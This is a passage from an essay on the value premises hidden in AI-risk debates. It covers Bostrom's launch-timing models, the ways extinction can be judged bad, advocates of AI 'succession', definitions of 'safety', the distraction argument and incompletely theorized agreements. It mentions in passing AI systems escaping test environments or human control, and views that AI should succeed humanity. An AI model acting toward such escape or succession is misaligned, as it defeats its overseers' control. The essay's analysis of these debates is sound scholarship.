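The same result follows from the formula used for Anna and Ben. The loss from extinction is 40 years per person and the benefit of success is 1,360 years, so *L*/*B* is about 0.03. Ben also counts only people alive now, but his ratio is 20, so he would accept a risk of at most about 5 percent. People who agree about whose lives count can therefore still accept very different risks. Ben was thinking of cures for known diseases, while in the model success gives him more than a thousand extra years, each worth as much as a year he already expects to have. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life, the model's limit on acceptable risk would fall from 97 percent to 33 percent.

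Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose launching now would carry a 50 percent risk of killing everyone, and each year of work removes 5 percent of the remaining risk. Under his equations, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent would take about 76 years, and at the model's death rate, about 85 percent of the people alive today would have died by then. A long wait is a disaster in the model because it counts nobody born in the meantime.

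From an impersonal perspective, the long wait is well worth it. Seventy-six years is less than one ten-millionth of a billion-year future, and waiting that long lowers the chance of losing that future by 31 percentage points. The forecasts in this example are identical, so the difference between a nine-year wait and a 76-year wait comes entirely from a premise about who counts.

Even a modest concern for later generations makes a large difference. One reader of the paper changed the model so that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the example above, that would delay the launch to about 22 years from now and cut the risk to about 16 percent.

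Bostrom's more elaborate models include people's impatience, their aversion to risk, the quality of life after a successful launch, and safety tests. Long waits are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace. In many versions, the best course is to reach the necessary capabilities quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers would learn most once they had the actual system to study. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving the work into military programmes, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

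### What the critics think he left out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that superintelligence could radically extend life if it went well, but he still finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He notes that Bostrom's earlier work on the far future helped found longtermism, the view that our effects on distant generations matter enormously. Readers upset by the new paper's conclusions will be told that these follow only from the person-affecting perspective. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone benefits from a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing which half of the analysis to publish first, since superintelligence might arrive before the other half is published.

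Even if a paper states a premise at the start, readers may repeat the conclusion without it. The comparison with surgery is easy to remember and repeat, but it does not mention that the patient has no descendants whose lives depend on the operation. A commenter complained that Bostrom stated such lines without the condition under which they hold. Bostrom answered that he had put the restriction in his subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. The commenter replied that existing people care about the future of humanity, so a reader of the subtitle would not expect a model that ignores it.

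Bostrom defended the restriction by noting that governments spend much more on their current citizens than on people in the distant future. They do, but giving future people little weight is very different from being indifferent to whether any will exist. He acknowledges in his paper that people may have preferences about future generations, which his models leave out. In the discussion he added that he would not endorse the person-affecting perspective as the whole truth, but that it might be one component of a more plausible view.

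Häggström also objects that the models mostly measure how long and how well people live, though people may want other things. He guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would find the question bizarre. His guess is untested, but it points to another value judgement in the calculation, that an extra year of life is good for a person whether or not she wants it.

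His remedy is to require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a step. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which he concedes may go too far. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, a conspicuous omission given the surgery analogy, since surgeons normally get the patient's consent before operating.

Another reader started from a footnote in the paper, according to which the probability of doom can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. In the simplest model, then, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people. If the remaining 3 percent each lived another 1,400 years, the average across the original population would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people would have had otherwise. By the standard of life expectancy, this outcome is an improvement, but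 nearly everybody would find it monstrous.

The reader then argued that the gamble is even worse than the massacre if future generations matter at all, because the surviving 3 percent could have children. Anyone who accepts the gamble but rejects the massacre therefore needs to explain why. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only what would increase life expectancy, and was not meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance beforehand.

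Those differences are real, but they do little to justify the gamble. It avoids unequal outcomes mainly because it has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. And a company that launches a system it expects to kill everybody is doing much more than allowing progress to continue. The reader's objection doesn't refute the arithmetic, but it shows that hardly anyone would act on life expectancy alone, so anyone who wants to use the model to recommend a launch has to add premises about killing, fairness and consent.

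### Dying out and being extinct

How killing 97 percent of people compares with risking everyone's death depends on what, if anything, is special about the last few percent. The philosopher Derek Parfit claimed that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 percent of humanity is much smaller than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone, because only killing everyone destroys the whole future. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) uses this question to sort out why people think extinction by AI would be bad.

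Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as we distinguish dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death, but they disagree about whether the absence of humans afterwards makes extinction any worse.

On what Torres calls equivalence views, the last person's death is as bad as any other, and extinction adds no further harm. On further-loss views, the last death is much worse than the others because the world then loses all future happiness, or art, science and moral agency, or projects that took many generations. On pro-extinctionist views, extinction makes things better, perhaps because human suffering ends or other species recover. Most people who hold this view still condemn killing anyone to bring extinction about.

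All of these views, except those of a few extremists, condemn an AI that kills everyone, so that case doesn't show how they differ. Torres instead imagines a superintelligent system that uses good philosophical arguments to persuade everybody to stop having children, and humanity dies out peacefully over about 120 years.

| View | AI kills everyone | AI persuades everyone not to have children |
|---|---|---|
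| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the suffering and the early deaths | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Terrible, often mainly because of the lost future | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | Terrible for nearly all who hold the view, though the aftermath is an improvement | Good |

A podcast guest who says that extinction would be terrible could hold the view in any row of the table. The differences between rows matter for policy because they affect how much it is worth giving up for safety. On an equivalence view, the loss from extinction is at most about eight billion early deaths and the suffering involved. Torres, who mostly accepts such a view, emphasises that this is already more than anyone can imagine, and that people who knew they were the last generation might suffer a despair that ordinary disasters do not cause. For longtermists, the loss may include 10<sup>58</sup> future people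 living in computer simulations, and eight billion is negligible by comparison.

Torres also finds disagreement about what "human" means. In earlier work, Bostrom defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. By the first definition, machines that killed us all would count as humanity, so humanity would not be extinct. Someone who wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and someone who hopes to replace it with something better could therefore both sign a statement against human extinction.

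### People who question whether humans should remain

Most of the positions so far come from philosophers and their critics, who disagree about why human extinction would be bad. A few prominent people in AI go further and question whether humans should try to stay in charge, or whether it would matter if they went extinct.

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from the results of their own actions. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a February 2026 talk, Sutton (2026) describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, and says people should therefore embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He had expressed a similar view the year before, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Part of his 2025 interview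 with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was about "succession to AI".

*What is the future of AI alignment?*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, gives more of Sutton's moral reasons. He argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, that they might eventually become our "successors", and that humans should not resist their rise. He also expects people to enhance themselves with technology, so the successors may include modified humans. He favours cooperation between people and AI and thinks both could flourish, and none of these claims implies that it would be fine for machines to kill us.

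Sutton's argument also leaves a value unstated. He goes from "AI is the inevitable next step" to "we should embrace it", but many inevitable things, such as ageing, are not worth embracing. He needs a premise such as "the development of the universe is going somewhere good", or "it is better to greet what we cannot prevent with pride than with fear". The first is a large claim about value, and the second is closer to advice about attitude. A pessimist might accept that advice if she thought AI succession was inevitable, but otherwise she would see no reason to follow it.

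The best-known remark on the subject is attributed to Google co-founder Larry Page and comes second-hand from Elon Musk. In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI about a 2015 conversation with Page. As Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, Musk said that Page predicted an AI utopia and called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over future digital life. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes a stronger version from the testimony, in which Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans and Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived.

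Musk was under oath, but he was trying to persuade a jury that he had helped found OpenAI to protect humanity, so the story served his case. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told". He is therefore less likely to have invented it for the trial, though repeating it does not make it more accurate. Page might have been teasing a friend, or making a philosophical point about minds that deserve equal concern. The testimony is reasonable evidence that they argued about whether humans should come first, but weak evidence of what Page thinks about extinction.

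The investor Peter Thiel gave an unclear answer on the record. The Nation (2025) reports that when the columnist Ross Douthat suggested Thiel would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated, said he didn't know, and remarked that there were "so many questions implicit in this". When Douthat asked directly whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes, added that he would also like us to solve our problems radically, and then talked about overcoming death.

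The pause, which many people took as a confession, fits at least as well with uncertainty about the question. Someone who hopes that technology will transform human beings may well wonder whether the results would still count as the human race. The exchange also shows how hard it can be to state a premise that everyone supposedly shares, since Douthat needed roughly three attempts to get an answer affirming the most obvious value in the debate.

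### How common these views are

Only a small minority of people who speak about AI risk appear to say openly that AI should replace us, or that it would not much matter if it did. The best available count comes from the September 2026 version of the podcast study, in which only a handful of about 100 optimistic chains on existential risk treated machines outliving us as acceptable, or at least as a consolation.

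The true number could be somewhat higher, because a technology executive who privately agreed with Page's alleged remark would have good reasons not to say so to millions of listeners. The idea also has its own interview series, "Worthy Successor", in which researchers and policy specialists discuss what should come after humanity. Faggella interviews Sutton for the series in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. But the guests are chosen for their thoughts on succession, so the series cannot show how widespread such thoughts are, and being willing to discuss a successor is different from wanting one soon. The public's attitude to AI successors is a separate question.

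A hidden wish to see humans replaced is therefore a poor explanation for most disputes about AI risk. It would be odd for LeCun to argue that engineers can make AI safe if he did not mind it being unsafe. A critic who accuses every optimist of betraying the species will usually be wrong about what the optimist thinks.

Disagreement about how much weight to give future people is probably much more common, and it is easier to miss. Bostrom's person-affecting models and Häggström's objections to them show how far apart two people can be even when both take extinction seriously and expect great benefits if AI goes well. Neither wants machines to replace humanity. In ordinary arguments about AI, few speakers say whether they are counting only the eight billion people alive today or also the generations that might follow, and a listener who hears only "extinction would be terrible" cannot tell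 which they mean.

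## The view that the hidden values sit in the vocabulary

A value judgement can be part of a word's definition, where an analyst looking for a missing premise may overlook it. The argument "The model is unsafe, so the company should not release it" relies on the unstated premise that companies should not release unsafe products, which hardly anyone disputes. The speaker has also made a value judgement in deciding what "unsafe" covers. Suppose a bank's model would help nobody build a weapon but turns down black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances. Some researchers would call it unsafe, while others would call it safe but unfair.

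Philosophers call words such as "cruel" and "brave" thick terms because they describe and evaluate at once. In 1938 the American philosopher Charles Stevenson pointed out that people can change what such a word covers while keeping the approval or disapproval that goes with it. He called this a persuasive definition. People give persuasive definitions of "safety" when they say that true safety includes fair treatment, or that safety properly concerns only catastrophes.

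In the September 2026 version of the podcast study, disputes over definitions made up only 4 percent of root divergences on existential risk. But the method can detect such a dispute only when speakers define a word differently, so it would find no conflict between two guests who both talk about "safety" without defining it.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Scholars mostly agree that a risk of human extinction is an existential risk, but few restrict the term to extinction, according to Vold and Harris's *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (2021). Broader definitions also include the collapse of civilisation, the permanent loss of humanity's potential, or suffering on an astronomical scale.

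Bostrom gave the most influential definition of existential risk in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. It covers outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he changed the second part to the destruction of its potential for "desirable future development". In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues prefer to use the term mainly for extinction, because people arguing about AI usually discuss that. The forecasters who spent eight weeks on AI risk in 2023 used a third definition, which covers extinction and any collapse to a tiny population or economy that lasts a million years.

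| Outcome | Extinction only | Bostrom, 2002 | Forecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone, then builds a thriving civilisation | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Half a million survivors never rebuild | No | Yes | Yes |
| A rich, populous world dictatorship lasts for ever | No | Yes, if it drastically curtails our potential | No |
| Eight billion contented people never leave Earth | No | Depends on what "potential" means | No |
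| A Nazi-style empire rules for ten years | No | No | No |

In the fourth row, someone who measures potential by the number of happy lives would think humanity had lost almost everything, because space could have held so many more people. Someone who wants a decent life for whoever exists would see no loss. Both could say that we must prevent existential catastrophes, and neither would notice the disagreement until someone proposed spending heavily on settling other planets.

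*Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* gives further examples of outcomes that might involve little or no bloodshed, such as a world locked into a single fundamentalist religion, or one where people deliberately replace themselves with machines that turn out to be unable to feel. Anyone who calls these outcomes catastrophes needs a view about what makes a future good.

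The forecasters' definition avoids most of this by using population and economic output. People with different moral views can then forecast the same event, but a permanent and prosperous slave state would not count under it. Even the narrowest definition needs some judgement. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will become unable to support life. The catastrophe would be early extinction, and calling it "early" implies a view about how long humanity could otherwise have lasted.

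The last row has attracted the most criticism. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a decade-long Nazi-style Reich as "endurable" risks because humanity could eventually recover. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, includes the objection that he set the threshold unnecessarily high and put enormous historical violence in a lesser category. Bostrom had written that "endurable" did not mean acceptable, and that such an event could be terminal for persecuted groups. His categories are based on recovery rather than suffering. But if a foundation funds only work on existential risks, the definition excludes preventing a ten-year genocidal regime without anyone having to argue that it matters less.

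### Arguments over the word "safety"

Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, describes an argument about who changed the meaning of "AI safety". Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted separate names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' AI systems lend fairly. He guessed that people who work on bias were broadening the vocabulary to stop efforts to prevent extinction. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that the early work on safe algorithms had always used a broad definition and that the British government had tried to narrow it in 2023.

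Each of them was in effect accusing the other side of a persuasive definition. The word is worth fighting over because institutes and budgets are attached to it. For example, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, The Independent reported. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would study "the most serious risks" and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

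The press release gives no criterion for which risks count as serious. The listed risks include chemical weapons, but also fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse, so the government was not separating future catastrophes from present harms. Ministers may have thought that other regulators should deal with discrimination, or that crime is worse. Peter Kyle, the minister in charge, did say that a government's main job is to keep its citizens safe and protected. But that value could also apply to someone who wrongly lost her benefits because of a biased algorithm.

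Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group long concerned with existential risk, suggested to Albergotti that people should name the specific problem they mean, such as deepfakes. That would clear up a lot of confusion, but a government would still have to decide which problems to fund.

"Alignment" raises a similar question about whose values count. Vold and Harris reconstruct an argument about the danger of AI systems whose goals do not align with "human values", but people's values conflict. A hiring system can do exactly what an employer wants and still be badly misaligned with applicants' interests. "Benefit to humanity" can mean that total gains exceed total losses, or that everybody gains. A policy that made most people richer and ruined ten million others would meet only the first definition.

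"Harm" is less technical but just as hard to define. If a bank refuses someone a loan, she is worse off than if the bank had approved it. Most people would call this a harm only if they thought the refusal was unfair, so they need a view about fairness before they can count the harms.

### What the critics want included

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories stated some of their values. They wrote that developers should build powerful systems only when confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions (reproduced in Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). But they did not say for whom the effects had to be positive.

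Timnit Gebru and her co-authors from "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, replied within days in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They listed three kinds of harm that they said the letter ignored: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from companies to machines, when the builders should be held accountable.

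They agreed that technology leaders should not decide, but they did not want to leave the decision to academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money either. They wanted a say for the people most affected, including immigrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering the outputs of AI systems, and artists whose work companies had used. Two of the values they found missing are therefore justice for people being harmed now and a right to take part in decisions.

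Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar made a related argument in a *Science* editorial that July, "AI safety on whose terms?". In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar summarises it as a case against a narrowly technical approach. A sociotechnical approach studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For example, a medical chatbot might pass every laboratory test and still hurt patients because a hospital used it to replace too many nurses. The passage Albergotti quotes lists human rights, social justice and democracy as the values at stake, and describes protecting them as part of making AI safe.

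Gebru and Émile Torres go further and criticise the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies that they think motivate this goal, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to the summary in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the underlying moral framework to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They also argue that people building AGI use phrases like "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

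The historical argument does not show that fear of extinction is mistaken. An idea with objectionable origins can still be correct, and many people, including Torres, would dread the death of everyone without holding any of the seven ideologies. The point about accountability is easier to apply. A company that publicises its research on controlling superintelligence can sound responsible by calling that work "safety", even if it refuses to disclose what data it trained on.

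The most philosophical version comes from AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) describe an "illusion of neutrality" around policies aimed at preventing extinction. These policies seem morally neutral because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. But when people compare policies by multiplying probabilities by numbers of lives, they leave out values such as dignity, because nobody knows how to quantify them.

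Suppose a policy would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. If we count 100 trillion people who might live later, the policy saves about 100 million lives in expectation, and hardly any present injustice would count for as much. Loi and colleagues accept that future people matter, but they object that the calculation treats a violation of someone's basic rights as one more harm that a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh.

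They also argue, in the calculators' own terms, that human rights abuses might weaken democracy, which might leave countries unable to cooperate against a threat to everyone's survival. They think this route to collapse is about as plausible as one through misaligned AI, but acknowledge that claims of bias against such complicated routes need more research.

### The distraction argument

Many critics say that talk about extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument like this:

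1. Talk about existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets AI companies steer public attention to future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

They find little support for the premises. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry about extinction. Executives dominate policy discussions in many industries, usually by playing risks down. California's governor signed several bills about deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one about catastrophic risks. The researchers concede that talk about extinction could cause some distraction. One of them,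 Risto Uuk, is not an outsider to the dispute, since he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, but readers can check these examples for themselves.

The reconstruction leaves out a value, though, because the word "distracts" conceals it. If a woman looks up from her crossword because the kitchen is full of smoke, nobody would say that the fire distracted her. We call something a distraction only if we think the attention belonged elsewhere. In neutral words, the conclusion is that talk about extinction takes attention away from present harms. To conclude that we should talk about extinction less, a critic also needs the premise that present harms have the stronger claim on our attention. Swoboda and colleagues neither state nor assess this premise. Someone who thought extinction was likely could accept the whole argument in its neutral form and still say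 that extinction deserved the attention.

A critic could defend the missing premise in several ways:

- The chance of extinction is negligible.
- We owe more to people who are being wronged now than to people who may be harmed later.
- The people with the least power should come first.
- Companies that profit from a technology should not choose which of its dangers everyone discusses.

The first is a forecast and the others are values. The researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" call the digital minds in the letter "imaginary", which suggests they meant the forecast. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, seemed closer to the second or third when she told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". She also said that the letter asserted a set of priorities by treating questionable ideas as given, which is close to the diagnosis here of the word "distracts".

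One could separate these reasons by asking a critic what she would say if she came to believe that AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone by 2040. If she relied only on the forecast, she would change her mind. If she thought that the least powerful should come first, she might change it too, since the traumatised workers and underpaid drivers would die along with everyone else. If she still refused to shift any attention to that risk, she would be relying on a much more demanding value than most readers of the argument have probably noticed.

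"Real" and "actual" can hide the forecast in the same way. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* called for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead of fearmongering about existential ones, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to it. But a risk is always about something that may or may not happen, so a 2 percent chance of extinction, if there is one, is as actual as the chance that a lending model will discriminate next year. Anyone who thinks there is no such chance needs to argue for that, because calling other risks "actual" doesn't show it.

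### Does talk about extinction reduce concern about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the factual claim in three online experiments. They ran these in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

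Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the studies. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

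| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only sign of distraction, the drop in perceived impact in the second study, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and did not recur in the larger third study. People in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. So reading about extinction does not seem to make people care much less about bias or lost jobs, at least right afterwards.

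Most critics, however, complain about where legislators' time, research money and newspaper space go, and these are scarce in a way that concern is not. A participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a newspaper that gives one more of its front page has less room there for the other. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, assume this scarcity when they say that resources spent on one possible future inevitably come from another issue.

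"Inevitably" is too strong. Loi and colleagues note that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. But a donor who wants to prevent extinction might otherwise have funded pandemic preparedness, in which case people who work on algorithmic bias would still have received none of the money. Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that AI ethics organisations were still receiving funding and that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown. His findings are closer to what the critics care about, but they cannot show how much more money or interest AI ethics would have attracted if nobody had mentioned extinction.

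### Values the critics leave unstated

The critics' vocabulary contains judgements too. Calling the use of artists' work for training "theft" implies that it was wrong, which many people in the dispute deny. "Exploitation" implies a view about what companies owe the people who label their data, and "hype" implies a forecast that the technology will disappoint.

Definitions of the opposing side's position can also carry hidden values. Bareis and colleagues say that longtermists consider the lives of all possible future people more valuable than the lives of people now on Earth. This could mean that future lives are worth more in total because there may be far more of them. It could also mean that each future person matters more than each living one, an alarming view that longtermists need not hold. A reader who understood it the second way would reject longtermism without having considered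 its main claim.

Critics state many of their values openly, more often than most people who warn about extinction, but they rarely say how much of one value they would give up for another. Loi and colleagues object to reasoning that lets benefits elsewhere simply outweigh violations of basic rights. Suppose a surveillance programme violated the privacy of a million people and lowered the chance of extinction from 2 percent to 1 percent. Loi and colleagues might reject it, or they might think that the right to life of eight billion people changes the answer. Their paper does not settle the question, just as Anna never mentioned her limit of one in a million on the podcast.

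"Stochastic Parrots" argues for giving affected people a say, but they will sometimes disagree. An illustrator may want to ban the image generators that a gig worker uses to advertise his business. Somebody has to decide whose interests come first, or at least how a vote should work.

### Doing both

Many people reject the choice between addressing present harms and addressing future ones. The title *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* sums up this view, and Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Swoboda and colleagues suggest that rules aimed at current harms may also lower existential risk, and that fear of extinction strengthens the case for regulating companies now. Supporters and critics of the pause letter agreed on some measures, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic images and text.

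Loi and colleagues accept that the two kinds of work could in theory inform each other, but they think cooperation breaks down once one side counts existential risks as categorically more important. If present harms lose every comparison, the people who work on them have little reason to expect a fair share. This is a good objection to longtermists who accept the full calculation, but it has less force against someone like the sceptical forecaster who thought a 1 percent risk to people alive today was high.

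The reply that we can do both works best for measures that serve both purposes, and helps less when a fixed budget has to be divided. A regulator with 100 inspectors can send 90 to look for discriminatory lending and 10 to test whether models can escape human control, or the other way round. Either plan does both, but people who agree on every forecast could still disagree about which to choose.

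## The view that leaving values unstated helps people agree

Some people think it is useful for speakers to leave their deepest values unstated, because people with different values can often support the same action. For example, supporters and critics of the 2023 pause letter both wanted watermarks on synthetic images. They probably would not have reached agreement if they had first had to settle whether an illustrator working today matters more than people who might live in the year 3000.

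### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave this kind of settlement its usual name in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He argued that people in legal disputes try to agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling any fundamental principle. When they get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more specific.

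Three judges might all rule that a factory must pay for cleaning up a river. One wants to deter other factories, another thinks people should clean up their own messes, and the third is following an earlier case. They can write only that the factory knew its waste was poisonous, without stating these different reasons.

Leaving values unstated saves time, since a court with hundreds of cases waiting cannot settle underlying moral questions before ruling. Sunstein also thought it promoted social stability and let people with different beliefs show each other respect. The losing side can lose a case without being told that its deepest convictions are wrong. In his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he extended the idea from courts to democratic discussion.

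Anna and Ben could reach such an agreement about AI by both voting for a law that makes companies report any model that escapes from a test environment. Anna would do so for the sake of later generations and Ben for the sake of people alive now, but neither would need to ask the other why.

Conversely, people can agree on a principle but disagree about cases. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online reference work, gives the example of people who all believe that governments must not discriminate by race but disagree about what counts as discrimination. Such agreements can prevent conflict while people work out what they mean, but they can also conceal widespread disagreement about cases. "AI should be safe" is an agreement of this sort, while the reporting law is much closer to what Sunstein recommended.

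The philosopher John Rawls described a more demanding kind of agreement, an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and moral outlooks endorse the same principles of justice for their own reasons. For example, a Catholic might support religious freedom because she thinks faith is worthless unless it is free, and an atheist because he thinks the state has no business with anyone's beliefs. Rawls expected such a consensus to last even if one group became more powerful, because each group would support it on moral grounds and not merely as a truce. Sunstein's judges may have no deeper theory, so they can agree more easily, but they have less reason to expect to agree about the next case.

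### A proposal for AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed using Sunstein's idea to unite people who worry about AI's near-term effects with people who worry about its long-term ones. Their two conditions were that the underlying disagreement must be hard to resolve in the time available and that the two groups must share an urgent practical problem.

Stix and Maas feared that policymakers would treat divided experts as competing interest groups. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s, and they think the field may have lost political influence as a result. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems, by contrast, kept to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Stix and Maas chose these cases to illustrate their point, and the treaty also needed two superpowers with their own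 reasons to sign.

One of their examples is regulation to stop governments and companies from using AI to shape what people see and believe. Someone with near-term concerns might support it to protect citizens from surveillance and manipulation, while someone with long-term concerns might support it for fear that a future generation could use the same tools to impose its values forever.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement of this kind can be brittle, because nobody has worked out what its limits are. Suppose both groups want companies to keep the inner workings of their most powerful models secret, to prevent misuse. A year later, researchers ask for access to check a model for racial bias, and the two groups find that they never agreed on how to weigh secrecy against scrutiny.

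The agreement may also cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to a better policy. If it is too vague, like a principle that developers should ensure responsible AI development, it may produce no policy at all. Stix and Maas, who give this example, call that outcome "a worst-of-both-worlds scenario", since people stop discussing their differences and get nothing in return. They propose tying every agreement to a specific measure, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

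### Existential risk without the far future

Introductions to existential risk often began with longtermism and the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In 2022, some effective altruists proposed dropping this moral premise because they thought it was unnecessary. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* that two forecasts were enough: at least a 1 percent chance that AI causes human extinction within his lifetime, and at least a 0.1 percent chance that a biological threat does. He thought each further premise was another place to lose the listener. Nanda was himself highly sceptical of total utilitarianism and did not really identify as a longtermist, but he thought this made almost no difference to what he should do.

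The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He pointed out that AI might kill his younger readers and everyone they know, which is easier to care about than the moral weight of people in the year 30,000. In Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias agreed that reducing existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas".

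Alexander did construct a case where the premise matters. The choice is between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1 percent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the people alive at the time. A longtermist would try to prevent the war. Alexander thought such evenly balanced choices almost never arise in practice.

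Nanda acknowledged that his shorter argument still depends on a value judgment. It assumes that people should spend a lot on preventing unlikely disasters, even though the effort may prove unnecessary. He defended this by noting that we expect bridges and planes to have far less than a 0.1 percent chance of failure, but he accepted that people could reasonably disagree.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, worked out what governments should spend if they ignore the far future. They considered a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expected to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The calculation is simple:

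1. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. With a world population below nine billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it.
2. They assume that the package lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade.
3. This saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million a life, the low end of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
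5. Benefits ten years away count for less in standard cost-benefit analysis. Discounting at 7 percent a year leaves $646 billion.
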